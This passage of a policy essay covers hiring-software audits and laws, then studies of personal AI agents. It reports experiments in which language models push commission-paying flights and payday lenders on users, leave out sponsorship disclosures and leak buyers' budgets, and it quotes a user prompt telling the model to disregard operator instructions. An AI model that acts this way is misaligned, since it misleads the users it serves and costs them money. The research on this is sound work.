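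For tools that give scores, the law's measure is based on how many people in each group score above the median. If 50 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women do, the ratio of the women's rate to the men's is 1.00. But if the employer interviews only the ten highest scorers, and eight of them are men, the ratio of interview rates, which is the one that matters to applicants, is 0.25.

Missing data caused the most trouble. In 83 per cent of the audits, some applicants' sex or race was unknown. For example, another 50 applicants might not have stated their group. If all 50 belonged to the group with 20 of 100 selected and all were rejected, that group's rate would fall to 20/150 and its impact ratio would be 0.44. If all 50 were selected instead, its rate would rise to 70/150, the highest of any group. Gerchick and colleagues calculated these limits for the published audits and found that, in the worst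 case, 70 per cent of the ratios could have been below 0.8. If the applicants with missing data resembled the others, the share would be 28 per cent.

The city did little to find such faults. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, called its enforcement "ineffective". The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had found one problem in 32 companies' published audits, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits. The staff also phoned the city's hotline with test complaints, and 75 per cent of the calls never reached the department. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that one caller was told to take the complaint to the employer. Their firm, DCI Consulting, performs bias audits.

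The department accepted 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It agreed to consult technical experts and ask for demonstrations of the tools. However, it declined to set up a process for finding violations without a complaint, citing limited resources. The largest gap therefore remains, because an applicant who doesn't know that software rejected her won't know to complain.

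The department may have become more active since. In November, WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) reported that the department had gained money, staff and a new research and analytics division under Sam Levine, who had been commissioner for ten months. It also reported that algorithmic decisions were among his priorities. It is still unclear how much this will change enforcement of Local Law 144.

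### Rights in force, rights postponed

Other laws give more people a way in, though several of the most useful duties are new or delayed.

| Law or case | What it offers | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Local Law 144, New York City | Yearly bias audit, published summary, notice to candidates | In force, with a record of weak enforcement |
| EU Platform Work Directive | Information, explanations and human review for platform workers; consultation of their representatives | Deadline for national laws passed on 2 December 2026 |
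| EU AI Act, rules on employment systems | Documentation, logs, human oversight and notice to workers | Postponed from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 |
| *Mobley v. Workday*, US federal court | Possible liability for the software's vendor | Still in progress in October 2026 |

The Platform Work Directive has the strongest rules on dispatch. Platforms must tell workers the main parameters their automated systems use and how much each one matters, which is similar to what the DSA requires for recommender systems. A person must make any decision to suspend or close an account, and the worker can ask for an explanation and a review. Platforms may not process data on workers' emotional state or private conversations. Most of these rights also cover the self-employed. But workers normally can't rely on a directive against a company until their country has written it into national law, so their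 position depends on whether their country met the deadline.

The AI Act classes software as high-risk if it filters applications, evaluates candidates or assigns tasks based on people's behaviour or traits. Its makers will have to document and test it, and employers will have to keep its logs for at least six months. EU lawmakers agreed in 2026 to postpone these duties, only months before they were due to apply. The employers' logs could serve as match records, but six months is short for a rejected applicant who first has to learn that software was involved.

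US courts are working out who is responsible when hiring software discriminates. Derek Mobley sued Workday in 2023, alleging discrimination by race, age and disability and saying that employers using its software had turned him down for more than 100 jobs. In 2024 a federal judge in California let the case go ahead on the theory that Workday had acted as the employers' agent. In 2025 she allowed other applicants aged 40 or over to join the age claim. Neither ruling decided whether the software discriminates. *AI Hiring Lawsuits Shaping Employment Law* (Mills, 2026) describes how the case is also testing whether vendors can face discrimination claims under state law.

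A second case that Mills describes, *Kistler v. Eightfold AI*, concerns whether an applicant's score is a consumer report, like a credit file or the background check over which Catherine Taylor lost her job. If it is, applicants could demand to see it and dispute errors. States are also adding duties. Since January 2026, Illinois has required employers to give notice when they use AI in employment decisions and has banned its discriminatory use, according to Cunningham and Witt (2026).

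### Who should hold the right to inspect?

An individual has the strongest claim to her own record. She knows whether the software misread her CV, and nobody else will check it as carefully. She can also act when a regulator is uninterested, and a lawsuit may force a company to hand over internal documents that an access request would not reach. But her record shows only one score, so an applicant whose CV Talenteria scored 5.5 could not learn that the same CV had also scored 7.23. Similarly, a driver cannot find a pattern from her own trips alone. Many people also will not risk a dispute with a company they hope will hire them.

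A union or works council (a body that employees elect to represent them) can combine many workers' records, as the Uber drivers did. It knows the work, so it can recognise a rule that looks neutral but penalises people for refusing unsafe deliveries. It can also negotiate a different rule, whereas an applicant can only contest her own result. German works councils have a say over technology that can monitor employees' behaviour or performance, and they can bring in an expert when they have to assess AI. Under the Platform Work Directive, workers' representatives may also choose an expert, and platforms with more than 250 workers in a country must pay for one.

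Worker representatives who check these systems answer to people who already have jobs, so they may care less about applicants and could even favour a system that protects existing staff from competition. Many gig workers have no representatives. Giving representatives access to colleagues' data also creates privacy risks, though a union rarely needs names to check whether waiting times have risen.

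Only a regulator can follow people across employers and protect applicants who were never hired. *Algorithmic Pluralism* (2023) proposes that the US agency responsible for employment discrimination collect data on which candidates employers reject, to find out whether the same people are rejected everywhere. The pymetrics study shows that this is feasible, but the researchers depended on a vendor that agreed to share its data and gave up any veto over the results. Britain's data protection regulator, the ICO, has also relied on voluntary cooperation, which employers with the most to hide can refuse. Its *Recruitment rewired* rests on evidence from more than 30 employers that volunteered to talk, and the ICO audited makers of recruitment tools with their consent.

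A regulator can also lack staff, as New York's did, or lose interest. A US federal memo in June 2026 argued that enforcing the law against disparate impact, which impact ratios measure, contradicts the main federal statute on employment discrimination. If only federal agencies had the right to inspect, a change in federal policy could end most inspections.

The rights work best together because each covers something the others miss. An individual should get her own inputs and score, and the reason for the decision, with enough time to contest them. Representatives should see the rule, any changes to it, and the results by group, including results for applicants. A regulator should be able to demand the underlying records from both employer and vendor without waiting for a complaint. This would add work for small employers, but vendors could do most of it, since they hold the models and logs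 for hundreds of customers.

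## Does a personal agent serve its user?

Job seekers and shoppers can now use personal agents, software that works for a single user. An agent should be on its user's side, but sellers may pay the company that makes and runs it. Economists call this a principal-agent problem, in which one party relies on another whose interests may differ from its own and whose work it cannot fully observe. Stocker and Lehr (2025), in *Principal-Agent Dynamics and Digital (Platform) Economics in the Age of Agentic AI*, apply the idea to AI agents in digital markets.

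Suppose a user asks for a flight to Mumbai and her agent finds one for $1,350. She can check the date and the airport, but she can't see that a similar flight cost $600, that the agent's instructions favoured certain airlines, or that the operator earned a commission. She also can't tell whether the agent is disloyal or incompetent, because she would get the same ticket whether it had overlooked the cheaper flight or been instructed to sell the more expensive one. Knowing which happened would show whether to improve the agent's search or change its instructions.

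### A commission on flights

Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, tested 23 language models for disloyalty to users in a task where the search was trivial. Each model acted as the assistant of a flight-booking site. The system prompt (the operator's standing instructions, which users normally don't see) explained that the site earned a commission from some airlines and suggested giving their flights priority. The researchers then showed the model two flights, and the sponsored one cost about twice as much as the other. They drew the sponsors at random in each trial, so a model's bias toward particular airlines could not explain the results. They ran 100 trials for each combination of model, reasoning setting and type of user.

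Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the expensive flight more than half the time.

| Model | Recommended the sponsored flight |
|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 83% |
| Qwen 3 Next | 70% |
| GPT-5.1 | 50% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 37% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 28% |

The sponsored flights cost between $1,200 and $1,500, and the others between $500 and $700. At the midpoints of these ranges, a site with a 10 per cent commission earns $135 from recommending a sponsored flight that costs the user $750 more than one of the others.

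Users whose occupations suggested wealth got the sponsored recommendation 64.1 per cent of the time, compared with 48.6 per cent for poorer users. Nothing suggests that a rich traveller wanted to pay double when the cheaper flight would also get her to Mumbai, though it might be reasonable to infer that she cares less about price.

In a second experiment, the user asked to book a particular airline that was not a sponsor. Every model sometimes mentioned the sponsored alternative, and Grok 4.1 Fast always did. The researchers found no false statements about prices, flight times or stops, but when models mentioned the alternative, they omitted its price 21 per cent of the time on average and its sponsorship 65 per cent of the time. Claude Opus 4.5 almost never described the sponsored flight more favourably than the requested one, yet it failed to disclose the sponsorship in at least 95 per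 cent of cases. Testing whether a model favours sponsored options therefore reveals little about whether it discloses sponsorship, and vice versa.

Wu and colleagues also told the models to act only in the customer's interest. This reduced sponsored recommendations in many models, but GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini mostly recommended the sponsored flight more often, in many cases over 90 per cent of the time. An inspector who finds this instruction in a system prompt therefore still has to test what the agent does.

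### How a user can push back

Maier, Sopa and colleagues (2026), in *Just Ask for a Table*, repeated the experiments with ten open-weight models, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o. Without a countermeasure, the ten open-weight models recommended the sponsored flight 46.9 per cent of the time, with a range of 17 to 81 per cent. They then added a short request to the user's message.

| What the user adds | Ten open models | Two OpenAI models |
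|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 46.9% | 53.0% |
| Act as my independent travel adviser | 20.1% | 16.5% |
| Disregard any instruction to favour sponsored airlines | 3.7% | 1.5% |
| Pick the cheapest flight with an acceptable schedule | 2.4% | 6.5% |
| List every flight in a neutral table, then pick the cheapest acceptable one | 1.0% | 0% |

The last request cut sponsored recommendations in the open models by a factor of about 47. In GPT-4o, this request from the user lowered the rate to zero, a better result than any operator-side measure the researchers tried. An operator's instruction to serve only the customer lowered that model's rate from 45 to 26 per cent.

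The table may account for less of the effect than the paper's title suggests, because the same request also includes a rule to pick the cheapest acceptable flight. That rule alone brought the open models down to 2.4 per cent. It works because the flights differed mainly in price, whereas someone looking for a job or a flat can't rank the options by a single measure. The researchers also gave the model both flights. An agent that does its own searching could produce a neutral table that omits the cheap one.

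In another experiment, a user in financial distress asked for help while payday lenders were the sponsors. The open models promoted a lender in 95.8 per cent of 1,000 trials, and the two OpenAI models did so in all 200. The researchers counted promotions by keyword, so the figures include a few replies that warned against the lender (under 2 per cent, by their estimate). Few users in financial distress will think to ask for a table.

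Wu and colleagues had summarised the choice between the flights in a formula for the log-odds, which rise as a recommendation becomes more likely:

log-odds of recommending the sponsored flight = α + β × (cheaper price − sponsored price) / user's wealth + γ × commission rate × sponsored price

Here α is the model's basic tendency to recommend the sponsored flight, β is the weight it gives to the user's loss, and γ is the weight it gives to the operator's gain. For a $750 price difference, the fraction in the middle is −1.5 if the user has $500 and about −0.004 if she has $200,000. Most models responded to the user's wealth, but they responded less consistently to the commission.

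Maier and colleagues found the same with GPT-3.5 Turbo. It recommended the sponsored flight 10 to 15 per cent of the time to a user with $500 and 88 to 93 per cent of the time to a user with $200,000. Raising the commission from 1 to 20 per cent changed how often it recommended the flight by no more than 7 percentage points. The commission influenced the agent through its instruction, which was the same at every commission level. An auditor who looked for a link between commission size and the agent's choices would therefore have found almost nothing, and might have cleared the operator.

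These rates depend on which language model judges the replies. Three models judged the same 1,000 replies and put the share of sponsored recommendations at 47, 65 and 71 per cent. An early version of the researchers' software gave 4.7 per cent because one judge ran out of space before it could answer. The finding about the table request is more reliable, since all three judges put the remaining rate below 2 per cent.

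Developers have released stronger models since these tests, but stronger models do not necessarily serve users better. In the first study, larger models treated users better in the Claude and Gemini families but worse in the Grok, Qwen, DeepSeek and Llama families. The two highest rates in the replication, 81 and 73 per cent, came from Qwen models released in February and April 2026. Each model needs its own test, and another after each update.

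### Labels, positions and wording

Sellers can also influence an agent through the pages it reads, without involving its operator. To measure this, researchers built a mock online shop and let three models buy from pages of eight products, randomly varying each product's position, price, rating and badges. The table shows how these changes affect a product that the model would otherwise choose 10 per cent of the time.

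| Change | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Sponsored" tag | 8.9% | 8.0% | 7.9% |
| "Overall Pick" badge from the shop | 24.3% | 19.9% | 42.6% |
| Rating 0.1 higher | 15.4% | 20.3% | 16.0% |

All three models were less likely to choose products tagged as sponsored, but a product's position on the page had a larger effect. Claude Sonnet 4 chose one product 4.5 per cent of the time when it was at the bottom right, and about five times as often when it was in the middle of the top row. If a seller buys that top-row position and the product has to be tagged as sponsored, the tag lowers the odds of selection by about 13 per cent, and the model still chooses the product roughly 20 per cent of the time. Telling the models to ignore position did not reduce its effect much.

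The researchers then let another model rewrite one product's description without inventing any features. In three quarters of cases, this made no significant difference. In the rest, the gains were large, such as 21.8 percentage points for a mouse pad when GPT-4.1 was the buyer. *A Cue's Hidden Price* (2026) reviews related work that suggests why an operator might miss this. Changing only an item's title can raise its exposure in recommenders built on language models, while the overall quality of the recommendations hardly changes.

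Agents may also prefer some tools to others with the same function. *Source Preference in the Wild* (2026) cites earlier research that found agents favour certain providers and certain positions in the list of tools. A company whose flight search always comes first in that list would gain customers without paying for individual recommendations.

Some of these are failures of competence, which better models may overcome. Wadi and Ma (2026), in *Does Rank Still Matter?*, found that agents search more extensively than people do. Their agents were least likely to inspect listings in the middle of a page, but greater reasoning effort reduced this neglect in every model that showed it. Position affected the agents' choices mainly at low effort. Greater effort requires more computing, however, so an operator could save money by giving free users an agent that is easier to sway.

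### Why labels repel and instructions work

Claude Sonnet 4 seemed inconsistent in how it treated sponsorship. In the mock shop, it penalised products tagged "sponsored". But in the flight experiment, when it answered without reasoning first, it described the sponsored flight more favourably than the requested one in 82 to 93 per cent of the replies that mentioned the sponsored flight.

The two messages probably have different effects because they come from different places. The tag is part of a web page and describes a product. Models learn from human writing, in which people often distrust advertisements. The system prompt comes from the operator, and developers train models to give it more weight than other text. Maier and colleagues think this privileged position makes a mild suggestion in the system prompt so effective. A stricter test would present the same payment to the same model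 once as a tag and once as an instruction. Wadi and Ma took a step toward such a test in a study of role-induced sponsorship bias. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) reports that their study varied the party a shopping agent works for.

If the explanation is right, labels that only the agent reads can backfire, because a seller who labels an advertisement honestly loses sales and a seller who leaves out the label does not. A seller who pays the agent's operator for a line in the system prompt does best. The label therefore has to reach the user, and the model should not decide whether it does. Chatbot advertising mostly works this way so far. *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026) found that official documents describe clearly labelled ads, separate from the model's answer. In ChatGPT, for example, ads may appear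 below the responses for eligible users of the two cheapest tiers.

### Advertisements served through tools

Agents receive some advertisements that their users never see. Many agents use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way of calling outside tools such as a flight search or a shop's catalogue. The model reads the tool's reply, and the user sees an ad in that reply only if the model passes it on.

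Pouryousef, Montazer and colleagues (2026), in *Ads for Agents*, searched for such ads in November 2026. Of the 101,363 open servers they examined, 579 (0.57 per cent) showed evidence of advertising, and 226 returned ads in response to test queries. The number of servers with ads is probably higher, because another 159,724 require a login. The practice is still rare on public servers, but the researchers identified 173 advertising networks that target agents.

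Only 9.3 per cent of the 6,499 ads the researchers examined were explicitly labelled as sponsored. The researchers looked for five kinds of disclosure, including the advertiser's name and the reason for showing the ad, and 42.2 per cent of the ads had none. About 65 per cent of the links hid their destination, mostly by redirecting through the tool operator's own address. Most of the ads that the researchers could trace to a tool's operator were affiliate links, which earn a commission if the user buys. An affiliate link does not prove that the tool steered the user, since the tool might have returned the same product without a commission.

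The ads changed with what the user wanted. The researchers measured the overlap between two replies by dividing the number of ads they shared by the total number of distinct ads across the two. If one reply contains ads A, B and C and another contains B, C and D, the overlap is 2/4, or 0.5. Repeating the same query gave an overlap of 0.94. Changing only the purpose of the query, for instance from asking about a topic to wanting to buy something, lowered the overlap by 0.40, but the disclosures stayed the same.

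Browser ad blockers would not help much, because the standard blocklist for advertising recognised only 4.5 per cent of the links. Pouryousef and colleagues propose adding a field to each advertised item in a tool's reply that gives the advertiser, the reason the item was selected, the commercial relationship and the link's real destination. The program that runs the agent could show these details to the user whatever the model writes. It might also withhold them from the model while the model ranks the options, so that sellers would not be ranked lower for labelling their advertising honestly. But the agent could then no longer rank products lower for being sponsored, which would hurt users if sponsored products are worse.

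A field like this relies on tool operators to fill it in truthfully. Auditors could check their entries against the links, many of which contain affiliate codes, but a private fee would not appear in the link.

### Agents on both sides

The seller may have an agent too. Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025), in *Magentic Marketplace*, simulated a market at Microsoft in which customers' agents searched for restaurants or building contractors, questioned the businesses' agents and paid for an offer. The researchers invented all the customers and businesses, so they knew the best possible outcome and could measure how close the agents came:

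customer's benefit = value × fit − price

Fit is 1 if the purchase meets every requirement and 0 if it does not. The researchers set the value at twice the average price of what the customer wanted. If a meal costs $20 on average, its value is $40, and a suitable $18 meal leaves the customer $22 better off. A $12 meal at a restaurant without the parking she needs leaves her $12 worse off.

When the researchers gave each agent the three best-matching businesses, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came very close to the best possible total. The agents did worse when they had to find businesses themselves, though the leading commercial models still beat a buyer who picked the cheapest restaurant with the right menu without knowing about parking.

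When the search returned 100 businesses instead of three, the total benefit to customers fell by 4.3 per cent with GPT-4o, 44 per cent with GPT-5 on its lowest reasoning setting, and 65.4 per cent with Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few businesses however many they could see. They also tended to accept the first offer they received, which the researchers estimated gave speed a 10- to 30-fold advantage over quality.

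No one had paid these agents to favour any business, so a bad purchase was a failure of competence. But a company that ran such a market could exploit the agents' preference for the first offer by selling faster delivery of offers. Payment would not be a factor in the ranking, but customers would still end up with the businesses that paid. The models tested were from 2025, and it remains to be tested whether more reasoning reduces the preference for the first offer, as it reduced the effect of position.

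An agent can also harm its user by what it tells the other side. In *When Agents Shop for You*, Alavi and Nozari (2026) gave a buyer's agent a written description of a consumer and had a seller estimate from the conversation how much that consumer would pay. For a buyer willing to pay $100 more, the seller's estimate was nearly $100 higher. The researchers attribute this to the agent staying in character rather than to a failure to follow instructions. An agent that presents its user as a surgeon who values comfort, for example, reveals a good deal about her budget. They conclude that no prompt can prevent this, and propose designs that give the agent less personal information, though this makes the service less personal.

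Hong and colleagues tested keeping records of sellers' past claims. These records would help against exaggerated offers, but not against a seller who has guessed the buyer's limit.

### What would have to be open to inspection

To find out whether an agent served its user, an inspector would need the usual match record and the following records of a purchase.

| Record | What it can show | What it can miss |
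|---|---|---|
| System instructions, with the dates of changes | A suggestion to favour certain sellers | Preferences the model learned in training |
| Commissions and other payments | Who gained from the choice | Affiliate income earned by outside tools |
| Tools used, who provides them, and their full replies | Ads and offers that the agent received | Products that a tool left out |
| Options rejected, in order of arrival | A cheaper offer that the agent passed over | Sellers that the agent never contacted |
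| Messages to sellers | Whether the agent gave away the user's budget | What a seller already knew about her |

With these, the inspector can rerun the purchase many times, with and without the operator's suggestion. Detecting a drop from 45 to 26 per cent, as with GPT-4o, takes about 96 runs of each version by the usual formula for 80 per cent power at the 5 per cent level. This is easy for a flight recommendation but harder for a negotiation, because the seller's agent may have changed since the original one.

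The user needs much less than this. If her agent had added that it rejected a flight on a similar schedule for $600, she would have spotted the problem at once. She could also check some of these notes by searching for the flight herself. An operator that wanted to deceive her would have to leave out the cheap flight, and an inspector could discover that from the tools' output.

An inspector can read an agent's system instructions in confidence. Operators will object to publishing them as trade secrets, and sellers could use them to game the agent. But a user has little reason to accept that the commercial terms, such as which airline is paying the operator, should be kept secret from her.

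### Disclosure, loyalty or a ban on payments

The mildest remedy is to require operators to disclose who pays them. According to Wu and colleagues, the US Federal Trade Commission already treats a ranking as potentially deceptive if it looks objective but depends on undisclosed payments. The DSA requires platforms to label ads and show on whose behalf they appear. Disclosure leaves the choice with the user, who may be happy with an agent that is free but earns commissions.

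The objection is that a disclosure helps only someone who reads it and can act on it, and nobody is there to read it when an agent buys groceries overnight. People may also find a conversation harder to resist than a list. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* describes two experiments by Salvi and colleagues with 2,012 participants. A chatbot that actively promoted randomly chosen e-books got many more people to select them than placement in search results did. But when participants could keep the book or take a dollar instead, those in the chatbot group were not significantly less likely to keep it, so there is no clear sign that they regretted the choice.

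A duty of loyalty would go further and require the operator to put the user's interests ahead of its own, much as a lawyer must for a client. It would cover conflicts that involve no payment, such as when an agent recommends its maker's other products. *Self-Promotion in LLM Recommendations* (2026) looked for this behavior in models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The duty could also cover the questions an agent asks, because an agent that asks which brands a user likes but never what she can afford may steer her before it recommends anything.

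The user's interests are hard to define, and a breach of this duty is hard to prove. A more expensive flight may suit someone who hates early mornings, and one poor recommendation may be due to chance. The duty is also hard to fulfill when one company acts for both sides. Suppose a buyer would pay up to $500 for a bicycle and the seller would accept $400. Every dollar that one agent gains for its user is lost by the other user, so the operator cannot get the best price for both. In the network that Zuckerberg has described, Meta would face this problem constantly. It could promise to keep the two agents' information separate, and an inspector could check that, but this would be a weaker promise than loyalty.

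A ban on payments from sellers would remove the most obvious motive for steering, and a regulator could check it against invoices without deciding which flight was best. But it would also rule out the transaction fees that are meant to keep Muse free for most users. If loyal agents were available only by subscription, people who can't afford $20 a month would have to go without one or use something worse. A ban would also not cover the maker's own products or the affiliate links in outside tools.

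A narrower rule might avoid most of this by allowing payments but requiring every seller to pay the same amount. An equal percentage isn't enough, because a booking site that takes a 10 per cent commission from every airline still earns $135 on the expensive flight and $60 on the cheaper one. If every airline pays a flat $60 per booking, the site has no financial reason to prefer either flight. The site would still profit more when the user buys than when it advises against buying. This matters because language models tended to buy more than the people they were imitating in a benchmark of 31,865 real shopping sessions cited by *A Cue's Hidden Price*. An equal fee also doesn't help sellers who refuse to pay, unless the agent has to consider them too.

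The rule on equal fees is the easiest of these to enforce, because a breach shows up in contracts and accounts. A duty of loyalty makes most sense as a backstop for conflicts that payment rules do not cover, and it would be of little use without the records listed above.

### The UK regulators' position

UK regulators have begun by applying existing law to AI agents. On 9 March 2026 the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) published two documents, according to the law firm TLT. One advises businesses that use AI agents on complying with consumer law, and the other discusses agentic AI and consumers more broadly. Under the guidance, businesses are expected to have people regularly review their agents' performance, including pricing information and refund handling, according to Reed Smith's *Regulators turn their attention to agentic AI*. If an agent produces results that break the law,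 the business must correct the problem promptly, especially when many people or vulnerable people are involved.

These duties suit a shop whose agent answers customers. Customers know, or can guess, that such an agent works for the shop. The provider of a personal agent is also a business, but its customers expect the agent to work for them. Reviewers who check prices and refunds could find no problems even if the agent consistently picks the airline that pays the provider.

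The CMA also works with the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the ICO and the communications regulator Ofcom through the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF). The DRCF's *The Future of Agentic AI*, a foresight paper of 31 March, describes a shift from AI as a tool to AI that acts on behalf of users, and argues that regulation should enable innovation while protecting consumers.

By the autumn, the regulators were addressing personal agents directly. The DRCF's *Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy* (2026), a joint statement of 30 October, explains how existing legal frameworks apply to them and what each regulator is doing. On 16 November the four regulators wrote to the Chancellor and other ministers, setting out what they expect of firms that bring personal agents to market (DRCF, 2026). KBY Technologies' *UK Regulators' Letter on Personal AI Agents* (2026) reports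 that firms must meet their legal obligations before they launch. The FCA's *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026) followed a week later with expectations for financial services.

The letter also contained a complaint about some of the firms, which Loosemore (2026) quotes in *Latest Agentic Score*: "engagement has not been consistently early or open across the relevant regulators". Muse had reached the UK by late November, so if Meta was one of the firms that engaged late, the regulators had little time to examine Muse beforehand. It would be easiest to ask for system instructions and commission terms in talks before a launch, because the operator can still change both without breaking contracts.

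Loosemore mainly criticises the government, which he says has not published a senior position on agents that use public services for citizens. The regulators focus mostly on protecting consumers, and a benefits claim is not a purchase. But an agent could still steer a claimant by sending her to a paid form-filling service instead of the free official page.

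## What happens to autonomy when agents choose?

Suppose a personal agent takes no commissions, bargains well and always finds the option its user would prefer. It may still leave her with less control over her life, depending on what autonomy means.

In one sense, people are autonomous if they act on values they would endorse on reflection. In a second sense, they also need other options they could bear to take. In a third sense, which underlies the claim to information that Rubel and colleagues defend, people are autonomous if they have the information they need to make important choices. Even a kind lie that changes nothing a person does can violate her autonomy in this sense, because it stops her from understanding her situation. In a fourth sense, people are autonomous only if nobody has unchecked power over them. Rubel, Castro and Pham discuss freedom as "undominated self-government"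 in *Algorithms and Autonomy*. A servant whose kind master never gives an unwelcome order is still not free in this sense, because the master could give one at any time.

The nurse from the earlier example now has a perfectly loyal job agent. It turns down two offers she would have refused herself and brings her a third, which she accepts.

| Sense of autonomy | The nurse's position |
|---|---|
| Acting on values she endorses | Satisfied, because the job suits everything she cares about |
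| Having real options | Not satisfied, because the other two offers were gone before she could consider them |
| Having the information she needs | Not satisfied, because she does not know that anyone else wanted to hire her |
| Freedom from unchecked power | Not satisfied, because the operator can change the agent's rules tomorrow and she cannot move her profile elsewhere |

Losing the two offers matters even though she would have refused them, because people partly discover what they want by refusing things. She would also have learned from another hospital's offer what her experience is worth.

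### Do wants come to fit the system?

An agent could also change the values it is loyal to. The argument runs as follows:

1. People see only the options that the system routes to them.
2. What they see shapes what they want.
3. Agents learn from what people appear to want.
4. So people's wants gradually come to fit the system.

If this is right, even the first sense of autonomy offers little protection. The nurse would endorse her choices on reflection, but she would be judging them by standards the system had helped to form.

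The first premise is too strong for most people today. They hear about jobs from friends and run their own searches. The studies of YouTube browsing records mentioned earlier also found that recommendations were not the main route to extreme content. But the premise is true inside some services. Known, an AI dating service, has no profiles to browse, so members see only the people the service picks for them. The premise will become truer elsewhere if agents replace people's own searches.

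The argument depends most on the second premise, for which the evidence is thin. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research as finding that personalised systems can shape users' preferences instead of adapting to them. A click is weak evidence of this, because a nurse who clicks on the ward job at the top of her list may want the same thing she wanted last year. To show that a system changed what she wants, researchers would have to measure her preferences outside the system, before and after she used it, and compare her with people who saw a different selection. In the paper's five-day trial, getting relationship advice from an AI could affect how willing participants said they were to ask other people for advice. That is a change in a self-reported preference about where to seek advice, not about what kind of relationship to have.

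Most agents work as the third premise describes, except that they usually learn from people's choices, which are an imperfect guide to what people want. *Should I State or Should I Show?* (2026) tested an alternative with 296 people who chose between pairs of lotteries. One AI agent predicted each person's choices from her past ones, and another from a statement she had written. Participants decided which agent should act for them. They also made the same choices themselves, without knowing that the researchers would use these to check the agents' accuracy. A written statement can include wishes a person has never had a chance to act on, whereas her past choices cover only the options she has seen.

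Even if all three premises are true, the result depends on what the agent does with its knowledge. Suppose the nurse wants 40 per cent of the vacancies she sees to be outside nursing. Suppose also that each month her preferred share moves a tenth of the way towards the share her agent shows her.

| What the agent does | Her interest in other work after a year |
|---|---|
| Shows exactly the mix she wants | 40% |
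| Starts by showing 20%, then corrects half of its error each month | About 37% |
| Always shows only the category she prefers | About 11% |

The second agent starts with an inaccurate model of her but does little harm, because it learns faster than she adapts. The third can have a perfect model of what she wants and still narrow her wants, because nursing is always her first preference. After a year, it would have good evidence that she is hardly interested in anything else.

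The rate of a tenth is invented. If the true rate is close to zero, all three agents are harmless. Still, the example shows that a more accurate agent is not necessarily safer, and that a single best suggestion is riskier than a varied list.

### The trusted adviser

Parents, teachers and friends filter what people see and shape what they want, just as agents do. If that alone destroyed autonomy, nobody would be autonomous. Delegation can also free people to focus on the choices they care about. Someone whose agent renews her insurance has more time to think about where to live.

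*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) supports part of this reply. It counts people as disempowered in a situation if their beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgements are not authentically their own, or their actions do not match their values. By this test, neither losing a skill nor deferring to someone else is disempowering in itself. Someone who can no longer navigate by the stars but has GPS, for example, is no less in charge of her journey.

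However, the comparison with doctors also shows what a trusted adviser needs. A doctor controls a patient's treatment and much of what the patient understands about it. Medicine guards against misuse of this control through ethical training and respect for the patient's own decisions. A personal agent has the same control, since it selects the options and describes them. A patient can also ask for a second opinion, but someone with one agent may have nobody else who has looked at her case.

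The reply works best for choices that people are glad to give up, and it assumes they have decided which those are. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026) surveyed people about such choices in everyday life and work. The participants were unusually familiar with AI and judged hypothetical situations, so they did not have to live with an agent's mistakes. The researchers also asked their open question about delegation only of people who were at least somewhat willing to involve AI, so the answers leave out the reasons of those who refuse.

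### A job agent that never suggests a change

Suppose the nurse asked her agent for nursing jobs three years ago, and it has found her good ones ever since. She then learns that a colleague retrained as a midwife on a funded course. The agent never mentioned the course because she had not asked about it.

She can ask the agent to look for nursing jobs without having decided to remain a nurse for life. The agent can still be defended because it did what she told it to do. Many people would find regular suggestions to change career irritating, and an agent that second-guesses its instructions could become paternalistic.

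Rubel and colleagues distinguish local autonomy, which is control over narrow decisions, from global autonomy, which is control over the overall course of one's life. The nurse had full local autonomy because she could accept or refuse every job. She may have lost some global autonomy even though no one took a decision away from her.

It is harder to say whether the agent owed the nurse the information. The authors think a supervisor who withholds what an employee needs to do her job fails to respect her agency. But if someone wants to eat better, nobody wrongs her by not sending her recipes. The agent seems closer to the supervisor, because the nurse stopped searching once it was searching on her behalf. A record of rejected options would not reveal the omission, because the agent never searched for the course.

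### People who did not ask to be found

The helpers in Forethought's sketch search for promising connections between people. Suppose one works for the founder of a small company who needs an accountant. It finds Teo, who hasn't joined a registry but once wrote online that his job bored him, and sends him a message.

Teo may be delighted. Friends make introductions like this too, and some of the best are ones nobody requested. He also gains an option without losing any. But a friend makes a few introductions a year, while helpers can easily write to thousands of people. If 30 of them contact Teo each day and each message takes two minutes to read and decline, he spends an hour a day on other people's searches. A helper that serves only the founder has no reason to take that hour into account. Teo could have his own agent screen the messages, but then he would need an agent just to avoid being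 interrupted.

The stored guess that Teo may want to leave his job could do more harm than the message, especially if his employer can find it. Rubel and colleagues think people have a claim to information about a system that restricts what they can do, if the system seriously affects an important part of their lives and the information would help them limit the damage. They think people also have a claim, under similar conditions, to correct false data. One unwanted message would not meet this standard, but losing a promotion because of a mistaken guess would. A helper can therefore serve its user well and still wrong the person it finds, and testing its loyalty to the user would not reveal this.

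### A dating service that picks one partner

Several dating services now choose a partner for their members. Members of Known, in San Francisco, talk to an AI matchmaker and pay $15 to secure a date, according to Axios' *AI wants to be your wingman* (2026). Amata, in New York, charges $20, plans the details, and arranges about 2,000 first dates a month. Global Dating Insights' *AI-Powered Dating App Ditto Gains Ground on California Campuses* reports that Ditto, a service for students, simulates 1,000 possible dates, names what it claims is the best match, and proposes a time and place.

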